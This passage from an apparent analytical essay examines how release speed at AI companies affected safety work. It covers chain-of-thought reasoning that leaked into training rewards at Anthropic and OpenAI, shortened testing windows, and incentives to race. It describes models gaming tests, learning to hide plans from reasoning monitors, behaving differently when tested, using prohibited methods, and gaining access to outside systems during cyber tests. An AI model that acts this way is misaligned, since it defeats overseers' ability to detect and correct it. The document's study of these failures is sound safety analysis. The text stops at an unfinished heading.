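The case for speed depends heavily on being able to undo a mistake. When a software release breaks, engineers can restore the old version in minutes and then look for the cause. If one of 16 changes is at fault, they can find it in four tests by removing half of the remaining suspects each time and checking whether the problem goes away. A post-training team could do the same, but each test may mean training a model again. All of Olmo 3's post-training took about nine days, and if each test took that long, the search would last 36 days. The search would also fail if the damage came from several changes that were each harmless alone, as OpenAI first suspected with GPT-4o. Fast, small steps therefore suit system prompts much better than data mixes, with rewards somewhere in between.

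Training errors usually come to light sooner than drug errors. Among the drugs in Downing's study that had a safety problem, the first problem appeared after a median of 4.2 years. OpenAI took a few days to notice that GPT-4o had started flattering users and about four months to find the source of the goblins. Developers can also test a new model in thousands of conversations overnight, which has no equivalent in medicine. But those tests find only the problems somebody thought to look for, and a model may behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. As in drug regulation, a bad decision to launch may stay hidden for months, even though everyone notices a delay at once.

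A company needs many decisions to measure how time pressure affects its error rate, and twelve model releases a year are far too few. Environment reviews are more like patent applications, because one company does many of them under similar conditions. Suppose its reviewers judge 50 flagged environments a week and normally get 5% of them wrong. The company could give a random half of the cases the usual time and the other half much less, then have someone slowly recheck every decision. To have a good chance of detecting a doubling of the error rate to 10%, it would need about 860 cases, which would take 17 weeks of reviews or about 70 years of releases. It could keep the hastily reviewed environments out of training until the recheck was finished.

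## The accidental grading of models' reasoning at Anthropic and OpenAI

Without such an experiment, the evidence on training has to come from individual errors. Anthropic and OpenAI both accidentally let graders see models' chains of thought during training, which the companies try to avoid. Both were releasing models every month or two at the time, so the error is a fair test of whether tempo can explain a training mistake.

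### Why graders should not see the reasoning

A model about to cheat on a coding task will sometimes write in its chain of thought that it is going to change the test, and a monitor can search for remarks like this. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), reading the reasoning can catch misbehavior far more effectively than looking only at a model's actions and answers.

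Monitoring a model's reasoning works only while the model has no incentive to keep its plans out of it. Suppose that honest attempts at a task pass half the time, and that cheating passes 90% of the time because the grader can rarely detect it from the code. If the grader sees only the code, cheating scores 0.9 on average whether or not the model writes down its plan, so training encourages cheating but doesn't discourage the model from writing about it. If the grader also reads the reasoning and gives zero to any attempt that admits cheating, admitted cheating averages 0, honest work 0.5 and silent cheating 0.9. Training then encourages silent cheating, which leaves no evidence in the reasoning for a monitor to find.

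*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), whose contributors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, calls monitoring models' reasoning a new and fragile opportunity. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang et al.) also warns that changes in training methods or data could undermine this monitoring. The damage could carry over to later models, because companies train new models on reasoning written by old ones. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, learned to reason partly by imitating transcripts largely from Opus 4.5.

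Anthropic expects less from the chain of thought than OpenAI does. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses Claude Mythos Preview, warns that models often leave important facts out of their reasoning, so reading it doesn't reliably reveal harmful intent. The company relies on the weaker claim that a model can't easily hide a long chain of reasoning that it must write down to complete a task. Training that rewards concealment could undermine this claim too.

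### Anthropic finds a small leak, then a large one

Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, is the earliest known case at Anthropic. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the AI safety organization Redwood Research says it thinks the cause was probably unclear priorities, because Anthropic does not seem to have decided whether to keep graders from seeing the reasoning. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) write in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that their review of Opus 4's risks supported changes to training intended to make models' reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor.

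By the time it trained Opus 4.6, Anthropic was trying to keep the model's reasoning from affecting the reward. In the February 2026 system card, Anthropic reported that a technical error had still let the reasoning affect the reward in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes (attempts at a task). In all of these episodes, a simulated user asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse. The episodes were concentrated late in training, when they may have had more influence on the finished model.

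On April 7, 2026, Anthropic disclosed a much larger leak. The code that calculated rewards had access to the reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's RL episodes. The affected tasks were using a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of STEM problems. The same fault had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and Redwood gives the share as 8% for those models too. If that is right, Anthropic had found one leak in Opus 4.6 and missed another that was at least 800 times as common.

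Anthropic disclosed the larger leak 61 days after releasing Opus 4.6, but the fault was already present while Opus 4.6 was training. In February, while Mythos Preview was in training, staff noticed it writing notes to imaginary reviewers. Reading the model's outputs would not have exposed the leak in the same way, because the outputs could look normal, so someone had to check what the grader received.

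The problem also affected later models. According to Webull, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report estimates that reasoning leaked into the reward in at least 2.7% of episodes for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. New controls are meant to bring the share below 0.1%. Some of the two models' training may have happened before Anthropic rebuilt its environment code in the spring. Because 2.7% is a lower bound, it is unclear how much the leak had shrunk.

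### Did the leak change Claude's reasoning?

Anthropic does not know what effect the accidental grading had. The effect depends on what each grader did with the reasoning. Code that checks whether a spreadsheet has the right total will ignore it. A preference model, which scores answers by how much people would probably like them, might give an attempt a lower score if the reasoning mentions taking a shortcut. Some of the graders that received the reasoning were preference models.

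The Opus 4.6 system card reports a result from a test called SHADE-Arena that looks worrying in hindsight. In this test, a model has to carry out a harmful task secretly while doing ordinary work, and a weaker model monitors it. Opus 4.6 mentioned the secret task in its reasoning 26% of the time, compared with 74% for Opus 4.5. One would expect this drop if grading had taught the model to leave such things out of its reasoning. But the test's instructions tell the model to avoid suspicion, and a more capable model would probably follow them better even if its reasoning had never been graded.

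A different test was more reassuring. Anthropic trained one copy of an early Opus 4.6 on the model's own reasoning about mathematics problems, and another on a paraphrase of that reasoning. The two copies did about equally well, so the model was probably not hiding useful information in its choice of words, at least in mathematics. The result does not rule out a habit of leaving out awkward facts.

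Redwood guesses that the accidental grading is not the main reason Anthropic's models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do. It suspects that Claude does not distinguish clearly between its reasoning and its answers, so training on the answers also changes the reasoning. If so, preventing accidental grading would solve only part of the problem.

### OpenAI's scanner

OpenAI had made this mistake too, although Redwood's post about Anthropic applauded OpenAI for apparently avoiding it. OpenAI built a scanner that automatically detects training on the chain of thought and ran it on past training runs. The scanner found the error in several released models, from GPT-5.1 Instant to GPT-5.4 Thinking. GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025 and GPT-5.4 in March 2026, so the error went undetected for at least four months. During GPT-5.4 Thinking's training, the affected grader scored 1.5%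 of the attempts.

OpenAI then investigated whether the grading had damaged the models and showed Redwood an early draft of its findings. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes three kinds of evidence:

- OpenAI compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that couldn't. They agreed about as often as two graders that couldn't see it and had slightly different instructions.
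- The monitorability score, a measure from Guan and colleagues of how well a monitor can detect things from a model's reasoning, stayed fairly constant during the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.
- In separate experiments, OpenAI deliberately put pressure on models' reasoning during RL. This did not change the properties it measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. All but one of the experiments affected more samples than the accidental grading had in any released model.

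Redwood mostly agrees with OpenAI that the grading probably did little harm. It estimates that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about the affected models. It still thinks there is roughly a 3% chance that the grading taught the models to stop mentioning something alarming, such as a desire for power.

The effect on rare remarks remains uncertain. Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned wanting power in 0.1% of the attempts that the faulty grader scored, and the grader marked down only those. That would be 15 in every million attempts overall (the review's figure of 150 is an arithmetic error). OpenAI's comparison of graders could not detect so small a difference, and the monitorability score might not change either, but the model could still learn never to mention wanting power.

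A small share of a huge training run can also be a lot of training. Redwood guesses that the run might have involved ten trillion tokens. If seeing the reasoning changed 1% of the faulty grader's scores, the changed scores would cover about 1.5 billion tokens. That could be more training than almost all the published research on how quickly models learn to hide their reasoning has used. OpenAI's experiments partly answer this objection, but they did not test whether a model learns to stop making rare, incriminating remarks. It might learn that faster than it learns to sound confident.

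Even in this bad case, Redwood expects the model's reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do something damaging. Developers would mainly lose early evidence that the model had bad goals, and later models trained on its outputs might also leave such goals out of their reasoning.

Redwood's agreement also depends on trusting OpenAI. The first draft of the post left out crucial facts, and OpenAI then added answers to Redwood's most important questions. But some of OpenAI's reassurances still rest on evidence it has not shared. Redwood says the post would not convince a reader who assumed OpenAI was choosing evidence to look good.

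### How many samples would have exposed the leaks

The simplest way to find a leak is to pick training episodes at random and read exactly what the grader received. If the leak affects a share p of episodes, each sample misses it with probability 1 − p. The chance that n samples include at least one affected episode is therefore:

chance of finding the leak = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Share affected (p) | Example | 10 samples | 50 samples | 100 samples | Samples for a 95% chance |
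|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | Mythos Preview | 57% | 98% | Over 99.9% | 36 |
| 2.7% | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, at least | 24% | 75% | 94% | 110 |
| 1.5% | GPT-5.4 Thinking | 14% | 53% | 78% | 199 |
| 0.1% | Upper limit of Anthropic's new target | 1% | 5% | 10% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | Smaller leak in Opus 4.6, at most | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | About 30,000 |

At five minutes a sample, checking 50 samples by hand takes about four hours. Even a company in a great hurry could spare that, so lack of time is a poor excuse for missing the 8% leak. Checking 30,000 samples at the same speed would take 2,500 hours, more than a year of one person's work, so nobody could reasonably expect a manual audit to find the smaller leak.

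The formula holds only if the person reading the samples recognizes the problem. An engineer checking whether the scores are correct might see the reasoning in the grader's input without realizing it shouldn't be there. If the engineer notices the problem in only half of the affected episodes, 50 samples expose the 8% leak 87% of the time instead of 98%. If nobody has told the engineer that graders should not see the reasoning, even a thousand samples may not help. Redwood makes the same point about its own proposal of 100 samples.

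Where the samples come from also matters, since someone who checked only coding tasks would never have found a leak in office work. Taking ten samples from every type of task would probably have exposed the large leak quickly, if it affected most episodes of the three types. Redwood suggests giving extra attention to the parts of training that most influence the finished model, which might have helped find the smaller leak. If all the episodes affected by that leak fell in the last tenth of training, they would make up as much as 0.1% of that part, and 100 samples from it would have up to a 10% chance of including one.

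Automated tests avoid most of these limits. Redwood's post proposes changing only the reasoning in an attempt and grading it again. If the score changes by more than its usual random variation, the grader is reading the reasoning. A computer could run this test on many thousands of episodes. Software that removes the reasoning before any grader receives the attempt would be safer still, because it would prevent harm when someone building an environment in a hurry forgets the rule.

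Redwood estimates that noticing the leak in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few person-hours, and that a process to catch most such faults before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks. The sampling formula supports the first estimate. The second is much less certain because it depends on how Anthropic's software works, and Redwood admits that it is speculating wildly about what happened inside the company. Anthropic later spent about a month rebuilding its environment code, although it repaired many other things at the same time.

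Anthropic had enough engineers to do the work even if Redwood's estimate is far too low. If prevention really took 20 person-weeks, the 150 product engineers whom the company moved to security and reliability work that spring could have supplied that much labor in less than a day. That leaves the question of why nobody did the work sooner.

### Pace, messy code, priorities and ownership

Time pressure is a plausible cause of the accidental grading. The backlog of unchecked environments in spring 2026 suggests that staff had too much work, and people in a hurry could easily miss that a grader receives the model's reasoning. They might also neglect preventive work, as in Repenning's firefighting model.

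But Anthropic describes the backlog and the leak as separate problems, and it traces the leak to several misconfigurations. The known backlog also can't explain the leak, which came first and was already present in the training of Opus 4.6, released on February 5. Environment production may still have been too fast before then.

Accumulated messy code probably made the leak harder to notice, since several misconfigurations could survive in software that few people fully understand. Hurry may also have caused the mess. Anthropic's code reviews may not have helped much. The company says staff reviewed only some of its research code and an automated reviewer mainly covered infrastructure. It is unclear which of these categories the faulty code belonged to.

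Unclear priorities explain Opus 4 better than the later models, since Anthropic had a clear aim by the time it trained those. That aim may still have been a low priority. Redwood notes that Anthropic's safety case did not rely heavily on readable reasoning, and thinks the company took more care over the things it did rely on. OpenAI valued readable reasoning more, and Redwood had heard that people there were working hard to protect it, yet OpenAI made the same mistake. Greater care might explain why OpenAI's known share was 1.5% rather than 8%.

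Redwood guessed that nobody was responsible for all the environments. This fits the several misconfigurations and the three unrelated kinds of task affected, although a single fault in shared code could also have affected all three. It would also explain why finding the small leak in Opus 4.6 did not immediately lead Anthropic to the large one. Someone responsible for every environment would probably have checked the others for the same fault, but a team responsible for only one could have fixed it and moved on.

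The lack of an owner and a routine check seems to be the best explanation for the large leak at Anthropic. It explains why the company skipped an easy test for months, and a company in no unusual hurry could have made the same mistake if it had the same gaps. This is an inference from the outside, and much less is known about the causes at OpenAI.

Tempo more clearly affected how many models the error reached. At a company that releases one model a year, a fault that takes four months to find can affect one model, or perhaps two. OpenAI released a new version about every seven weeks, so the same fault could reach two or three. At Anthropic, the leak affected Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview before the company disclosed it. Faster releases therefore make quick detection more valuable, even if they don't cause the original mistake.

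Time pressure could explain the error in both cases, but so could other causes. Anthropic acknowledges its fast pace and the leak, but does not say that the pace led to the leak. The evidence that OpenAI was in a hurry is little more than its release dates.

Anthropic could learn more by checking when each leaking environment was built, by which team, and how many others that team was building at the time. Suppose 12% of the environments that teams built in their busiest months leaked, compared with 4% of those the same teams built in quieter months. Pace would be a likely cause, provided the two groups contained similar tasks. But if nearly all the leaks came from one faulty template that teams copied in busy and quiet months alike, slowing down would have helped little unless someone used the time to check the template.

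## How release dates shorten safety testing

Most safety tests need a nearly finished model, so they come last, just before the release date. If earlier work takes longer than expected and the date doesn't change, less time is left for testing.

### Testing absorbs the delay

Suppose a company plans 12 weeks of training and four weeks of testing, and promises customers a launch at the end of week 16. If training takes 15 weeks and the launch date doesn't move, only one week is left for testing. A 25% overrun in training has cut testing time by 75%. This can happen without anyone deciding that safety matters less. Since people usually underestimate how long work will take, testing will lose time more often than it gains any.

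The damage depends on how long problems take to find. The simplest assumption is that testers are as likely to find a problem on one day as on any other. If finding it takes m days on average, the chance of finding it within t days is:

chance = 1 − e^(−t/m)

The table's 30-day average is only an illustration. The last column assumes that the tests would miss four in ten problems no matter how long they ran, for example because the model behaves well whenever it recognizes a test.

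| Days of testing | Chance of finding a problem the tests can detect | Chance of finding any given problem |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 9% |
| 7 | 21% | 12% |
| 28 | 61% | 36% |
| 60 | 86% | 52% |
| 180 | Over 99% | 60% |

In the example, the overrun lowers the chance of finding a detectable problem from 61% to 21%. The first weeks of testing raise that chance much more than the last ones, so the formula supports testing for longer than five days but gives little reason to test for six months.

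A company can also make up for lost testing days by working faster. Five days would be as good as 60 if automation and extra staff found problems 12 times as quickly. That may be realistic for a test that asks a model thousands of fixed questions, but it is much less realistic for an expert who has to learn how the model behaves, suspect a problem and work out how to check for it.

### Why a late discovery gets a patch

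Suppose a model has learned a bad habit from a faulty reward. A patch, such as an instruction in the system prompt, takes one day, but there is a 30% chance that the habit returns and takes another 20 days to fix. On average, the patch leads to seven days of work.

If the team discovers the habit early in post-training, it can go back to a checkpoint and correct the reward, which takes less work than the patch. Anthropic lost three days of training when it did this with Mythos Preview. If the team discovers the same habit in the final week, the patch takes less work, because fixing the cause may mean repeating all of post-training, which took about nine days for Olmo 3.

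A deadline makes the patch look even better. The nine days of retraining would come before the launch, when everyone would notice them, while the possible 20 days of work would come afterwards and might fall to another team. Retraining also produces a new version of the model, and the old test results may not apply to it. A team that correctly chooses to retrain in the last week could therefore release a model that nobody has had time to test properly.

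### GPT-4o's week of testing

The most detailed account of shortened safety testing concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. The launch was the company's first big chance to apply its new procedure for catastrophic risks, such as help with building biological weapons. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date and that testers had fitted these evaluations into a single week. The company had invited staff to a launch party before testing began, and three people said that some of the safety team felt pressure to hurry.

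A member of the testing team told the Post that a week had been enough to complete the tests, but called the timing "squeezed" and said the team was rethinking its approach. OpenAI's spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners and said it would allow more time in future.

The team knew in advance that time would be short, so it held rehearsals, booked human evaluators in several cities and warned the advisory group reviewing the results that it would have little time. In April, OpenAI's leaders also agreed that if the tests found something alarming, the company would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

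The fallback was a good idea because a bad result would have meant OpenAI giving up some improvements rather than the whole launch, so people had less reason to explain it away. But it could only help with problems found within the week. The account is strong evidence that testing was rushed, since it includes an admission from someone who ran the tests, but it is not evidence of an error. Staff expected the model to pass, and none of the people the Post quoted pointed to a danger that the tests had missed.

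### Days instead of months

Eleven months after that launch, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers only days to examine new models. GPT-4's testers had six months, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some testers had less than a week. The claim came from eight people who were OpenAI staff or outside testers, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). Testers had found some of GPT-4's worrying capabilities only after two months. If such discoveries took 60 days on average, five days of testing would produce them 8% of the time, though one example can't establish an average.

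OpenAI had also cut back on a slow and expensive kind of test. A malicious user may get much more dangerous help from a model by training it further. To measure this risk, a developer has to do the extra training itself, which requires specially made data and outside experts. OpenAI had promised such tests but, according to the Financial Times, had run them only on older, less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini, for example, included a result for GPT-4o but none for newer models.

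Another complaint was that OpenAI tested checkpoints and then released a later version. A former employee called this bad practice, while OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Testing a checkpoint is one of the few ways to save time, because the tests can run while training continues. But it misses faults that arise at the end of training. In Opus 4.6, for example, the smaller leak of reasoning into the reward was concentrated late in training. Repeating the most important tests on the final version would catch many of these faults and take only a day or two.

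Johannes Heidecke, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI pointed to its automated tests. Automation is a fair objection to measuring testing in days, since a day of testing in 2025 could cover far more than a day in 2023. But it doesn't address the testers' claim that their own work had become less thorough. They knew what they no longer had time to do, though people whose time has just been cut may overestimate what they would have found with more.

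### The code red before GPT-5.2

After Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 with excellent results, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" that moved staff and computing power to ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, less than a month after GPT-5.1. The Wall Street Journal reported, in an article that Low (2025) appears to have reposted, that executives had overruled some employees who wanted more time to improve the model. According to BGR's *ChatGPT's Big GPT-5.2 Upgrade Expected This Week*, The Verge reported that OpenAI had planned the release for later in December but moved it up because of competitors' progress.

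Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's head of applications, denied that the company had rushed the release and said the new model was safer than earlier ones (Axios, *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble*). *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) reports Simo as saying that the code red had helped with the release but was not the reason for its date. OpenAI had worked on the model for many months, and some customers had been trying it for several weeks, which would mean it existed before the code red.

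Both accounts could be largely true. A company can spend months on a model, give it to customers and still bring the launch forward by a week or two. The early customers, such as the legal software company Harvey, were finding out how well the model did their work, which does not replace testing for dangerous behavior. The employees reportedly wanted a better model, which may have had nothing to do with safety.

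It is unclear how many days the safety tests had and whether that number changed. If the launch moved up by ten days and testing shrank from 30 days to 20, the chance of finding a typical problem would fall from 63% to 49%, by the earlier formula. If the safety tests were already over, launching earlier would not have reduced safety. The dispute is better evidence that competitors influence release dates than that this release was unsafe.

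### Claude Opus 4.6 helps to test itself

Hurried staff at Anthropic had Opus 4.6 debug its own evaluation software and analyze the results. A model with bad intentions could alter the tests meant to expose it, and even an honest model could introduce a bug that a hurried engineer doesn't notice. Anthropic warns that teams on compressed schedules may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

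Anthropic thought the risk was small this time because models trained by its current methods are unlikely to have dangerous goals, and because it had found no sign of such goals in Opus 4.6. The second reason is partly circular, since some of the evidence came from software that Opus 4.6 had helped debug. Using an older model for the debugging would have removed most of the circularity, though its help would have been somewhat worse.

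AI assistance also caught mistakes. When Anthropic tried using Claude to compare results across models, the comparison revealed grading failures and a task in which Opus 4.6 had used prohibited methods. Staff had found the same fault in the previous model by reading transcripts themselves. Banning AI help would therefore make some tests worse, at least while staff have too little time to read everything.

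The Opus 4.6 tests were also too easy for the model. Anthropic wanted to know whether it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, a threshold that calls for extra precautions, but the automated tests could no longer rule this out. In one test, the model made a piece of code run 427 times as fast. Anthropic estimated that an expert would need 40 hours to make it 300 times as fast. Spending more days on the same tests would not have helped. Harder tests take time to build, and Opus 4.6 came out 73 days after Opus 4.5.

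The judgment rested mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether the model would probably be able to replace an entry-level researcher after three months of improvements to the tools around it. Eleven people thought this unlikely, three thought it likely and two thought the model could already do it. Some of those last five had given other answers that conflicted with this, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks. Anthropic contacted all five, found that each had either misjudged the threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection, and reported the result as 0 out of 16.

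Critics thought this a flimsy basis for such an important judgment. Anthropic followed up only the alarming answers, but some of the other 11 respondents might also have misunderstood the question, and a second conversation could have changed their answers in the other direction. The sample was also small. Even if 17% of all technical staff believed that the model could replace a researcher, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about 5% of the time.

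The judgment mattered less because Anthropic took the main precautions anyway. It already had the required level of security, and it prepared a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which it published five days after the launch. The survey method is more worrying. Questioning 16 colleagues takes a few days, which will appeal to a company in a hurry, and those colleagues may know that an inconvenient answer could delay a launch.

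Some of the analysis continued after release. By March 6, better detection software had found 17 more cases of cheating in two tests of the model's ability to search for information and answer hard questions. The corrections changed its scores by less than a quarter of a percentage point, which was unimportant here, but the same delay in a safety test could matter a good deal.

### Outside testers

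Independent testers have even less control over the schedule than a company's own staff, because they depend on the company for early access to the model. A delay in training shortens their testing time too. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had one week to test Opus 4.6 for biological risks. In July 2026, some testers said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks.

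Testers may not get full use of even those days, because they often share a single connection to the model, with a cap on usage. If five groups split a connection that one group could use fully, each gets one day's work out of five days of access, and by the earlier formula its chance of finding a typical problem falls from 15% to 3%. Testing has also become more expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said that a realistic hacking test would need unpublished software flaws, which cost $50,000 to $100,000 each.

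Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluator METR, traced most of these difficulties to the fact that companies give testers access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them. A tester who demands another two weeks may not get access to the next model. This dependence also affects the evidence, because it gives testers a reason to complain less than they would like, or to do so anonymously.

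### Learning from limited use

Developers reasonably reply that testing can't find everything, however long it lasts. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behavior and that test conditions never quite match real use, so developers should add a stage of limited, closely monitored use and be ready to withdraw the model. For example, OpenAI let some staff use a model for very long tasks, then paused it after seeing failures that its tests had missed.

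Shorter tests are more likely to miss rare failures. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation in 100,000, a test of 2,000 conversations has a 2% chance of including a case. If 100 employees each have 20 conversations a day for 50 days, the chance rises to 63%, and their conversations are more like those of real users. Releasing the model to everyone would reveal the failure faster, but at ten million conversations a day, it would happen about 100 times on the first day.

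Limited use also takes time. A company that shortens its tests because real use is more informative, then opens the model to the public after only a few days of limited use, has shortened both stages. Someone also has to recognize the failure, and users' reactions may not reveal it. For example, the customers who tried GPT-4o's flattering update in an A/B test seemed to like it.

A harder objection is that a model can do harm before release. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, argues that external deployment is no longer the important barrier, because a capable model with bad goals would already cause harm during training or internal tests. Events in 2026 partly supported his argument, when several companies' models gained access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. These episodes also weaken the case for simply testing longer, since longer testing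 means running a model that may be dangerous for more time.

Some evaluators want outside testing to happen during training, which would ease the pressure from release dates. Testers would have weeks rather than days, and a team that learned of a fault halfway through could still correct its cause with little extra work. The final version would need another check, but a shorter one. Testers might still be rushed, however. If a model must pass tests before staff can use it, colleagues who want it for their own work will press for quick results, and their deadlines are much less visible to outsiders than a launch date.

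### Astra, and a date that moved

Many people blamed the incidents of 2026 on haste. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026), Helen Toner, who left OpenAI's board in 2023, says that OpenAI and Anthropic are moving too fast to do things well and that this explains what happened at both. Toner knows the industry but was not at either company at the time. Anthropic described its own incidents as a failure of operational security combined with faults in its models' behavior. Haste could have caused such a failure, but so could inexperience, since few people had ever had to contain models this capable.

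OpenAI then slowed the release of its next model, Astra, because it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking capabilities. It said on August 7 that it would expand its safety tests and pause any internal work that did not meet stricter security rules (first reported in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)). This may have been the first time a leading developer publicly slowed a model specifically because of its hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

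Astra came out 27 days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that the model reached the critical level, which means it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), limited the strongest hacking capabilities to a small group of trusted testers. It is unclear how many of the 27 days were extra, or what the added tests found.

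OpenAI had also postponed a model in the summer of 2025, whose weights the public would be able to download. Altman said that the company needed time for more safety tests, according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*. Release dates can therefore move, but in both cases a mistake would have been unusually serious, because OpenAI could not have recalled the downloadable model and Astra could have helped people break into well-protected systems. With Astra, OpenAI also had a written threshold, so an employee who wanted a delay could point to a rule instead of a vague worry. Politicians and journalists were also watching closely by August 2026. When a model's problem is less dramatic, people who want to delay it have none of these advantages.

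### Why one company may not slow down alone

The people who complained about OpenAI's testing in 2025 said the company was trying to keep up with Google, Meta and xAI. A simple game shows how competition could lead two companies to test less than either would like. Each chooses to test for either a month or a week. If they release together, each earns 10. If one releases first, it earns 14 and the other earns 4. A company that tests for only a week also loses 3, on average, from faults it missed.

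| | Rival tests for a month | Rival tests for a week |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests for a month | Earns 10 | Earns 4 |
| Company tests for a week | Earns 11 | Earns 7 |

Whatever the rival does, the company earns more by testing for a week. The rival reasons the same way, so both test for a week and each earns 7, although each would earn 10 if both tested for a month.

The result depends on the size of the loss from missed faults. If the loss is 7 instead of 3, a month of testing is better whatever the rival does, which might be why OpenAI was willing to delay Astra by itself. But a company counts only the losses it bears. If a model helps criminals break into a hospital's computers, most of the harm falls on others, so companies may test too little even without a rival.

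The game probably exaggerates the value of being first. OpenAI had an early lead in AI for coding, but Kahn notes that Anthropic later overtook it among business customers by some measures. If customers readily switch to a better or more reliable model, a month's delay does a company much less harm than the table implies. In that case, some of the pressure that companies attribute to competitors may come from their own habits and promises, as in the speed trap.

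### Coordinated pacing and minimum testing times

If competition is the cause, the obvious remedy is for companies to slow down together. Anthropic distinguishes between pacing within one company, which means choosing safety over speed when they conflict, and pacing across the field, which needs governments as well as companies. In a July 2026 letter, more than 1,000 employees of the top AI companies asked the US government to find a way to slow the technology if progress became too rapid. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, and OpenAI and Anthropic, which both endorsed the letter, continued developing new models.

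Anthropic wants a lawful, verifiable and effective mechanism as soon as possible. "Lawful" probably refers to competition law, which rivals could be breaking if they agree to delay their products. Verification matters because a small penalty is enough only when each company can check on the other. Suppose the penalty for testing for only a week is 2. A company that does so then earns 9 instead of 11 if its rival tests for a month, so it prefers to test for a month too. But if it suspects that the rival will cheat, it expects to earn 5 by testing for a week and only 4 by testing for a month. A penalty of more than 3 would work even without trust, provided that somebody can detect the cheating.

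Governments could also require a minimum testing time. In the example at the start of this section, a four-week minimum would make the training overrun delay the launch by three weeks instead of shortening testing. Managers who wanted to keep the date would have to shorten training or drop a feature. Because rivals would face the same minimum, no company would lose customers by obeying it.

A general duty to test is a much weaker safeguard against rushed testing. The EU's AI Act requires developers to formally evaluate their most powerful models for risks, as The Decoder explained before those rules took effect, but a company can still rush a formal evaluation. OpenAI said it had tested GPT-4o extensively to honor a promise to the White House, but it did the evaluations for catastrophic risks in one week.

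The effect of a minimum testing period would depend on its details. If the period started with the first checkpoint, a company could use up most of it before the final version existed. If the rule set a number of days but no level of access, testers could spend a month sharing one slow connection. Regulators would also need to exempt urgent repairs, or a company that found a dangerous fault in a public model would have to wait weeks to replace the model. Exempting all small updates would be riskier, since OpenAI thought the flattering version of GPT-4o was a fairly subtle update.

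A minimum testing period would not solve the problem of tempo either. In 2026, Anthropic released a new Claude model every 25 days on average. At that rate, it would have an average of 1.2 models in testing at once with a 30-day minimum, and 2.4 with a 60-day minimum. If the same people had to test them all, doubling the minimum would keep each model in testing twice as long without giving testers more time to spend on it.

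## Freezes and holds

A company whose reviewers have fallen behind can pause work to keep new errors out, let the reviewers catch up, and give people time to recheck what they approved in a hurry. The effect depends on what the company pauses. A freeze on changes to its RL environments, for example, still lets models train in the existing ones. A hold delays a single model for a fixed time, whether or not anyone suspects a problem. After an incident, a company may also halt something already under way, such as a training run or staff access to a model, until it understands what went wrong.

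### How long a cleared backlog stays clear

Suppose 200 environments are waiting and a company's reviewers can check 50 a week. If no more arrive, the reviewers clear the backlog in four weeks. If new environments then arrive at 55 a week, as in the earlier example, the backlog grows by five a week and reaches 200 again after 40 weeks.

The backlog could return much sooner, because the calculation assumes that teams stop building environments during the freeze. If they keep building 55 a week, the unchecked environments accumulate with the builders instead of in the reviewers' queue. If the teams then hand them all in when the freeze ends, 220 arrive on the first day, which is more than the company started with.

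A lasting improvement needs fewer arrivals or faster checking. The last column of the table comes from the earlier queue formula.

| Change after the freeze | Arrivals a week | Checks a week | Unchecked environments in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 50 | Grows by 5 a week |
| Each check takes 10% less time | 55 | 55.6 | 99 on average |
| Each check takes 20% less time | 55 | 62.5 | 7 on average |
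| Teams build fewer environments | 45 | 50 | 9 on average |

A company that uses a freeze to make its checks 10% faster barely keeps up afterwards, while one that makes them 20% faster has almost no backlog. This is a reason to spend some of the freeze on better tools, even if the existing backlog then takes longer to clear.

The company could instead repeat the freeze for four weeks after every 40 weeks of normal work. In each 44-week cycle, 2,200 environments would arrive, exactly as many as the reviewers can check. But this works only if the freeze cuts production by about 9%, so it fails if teams keep building environments during the freeze to submit when it ends.

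### Anthropic freezes its environments

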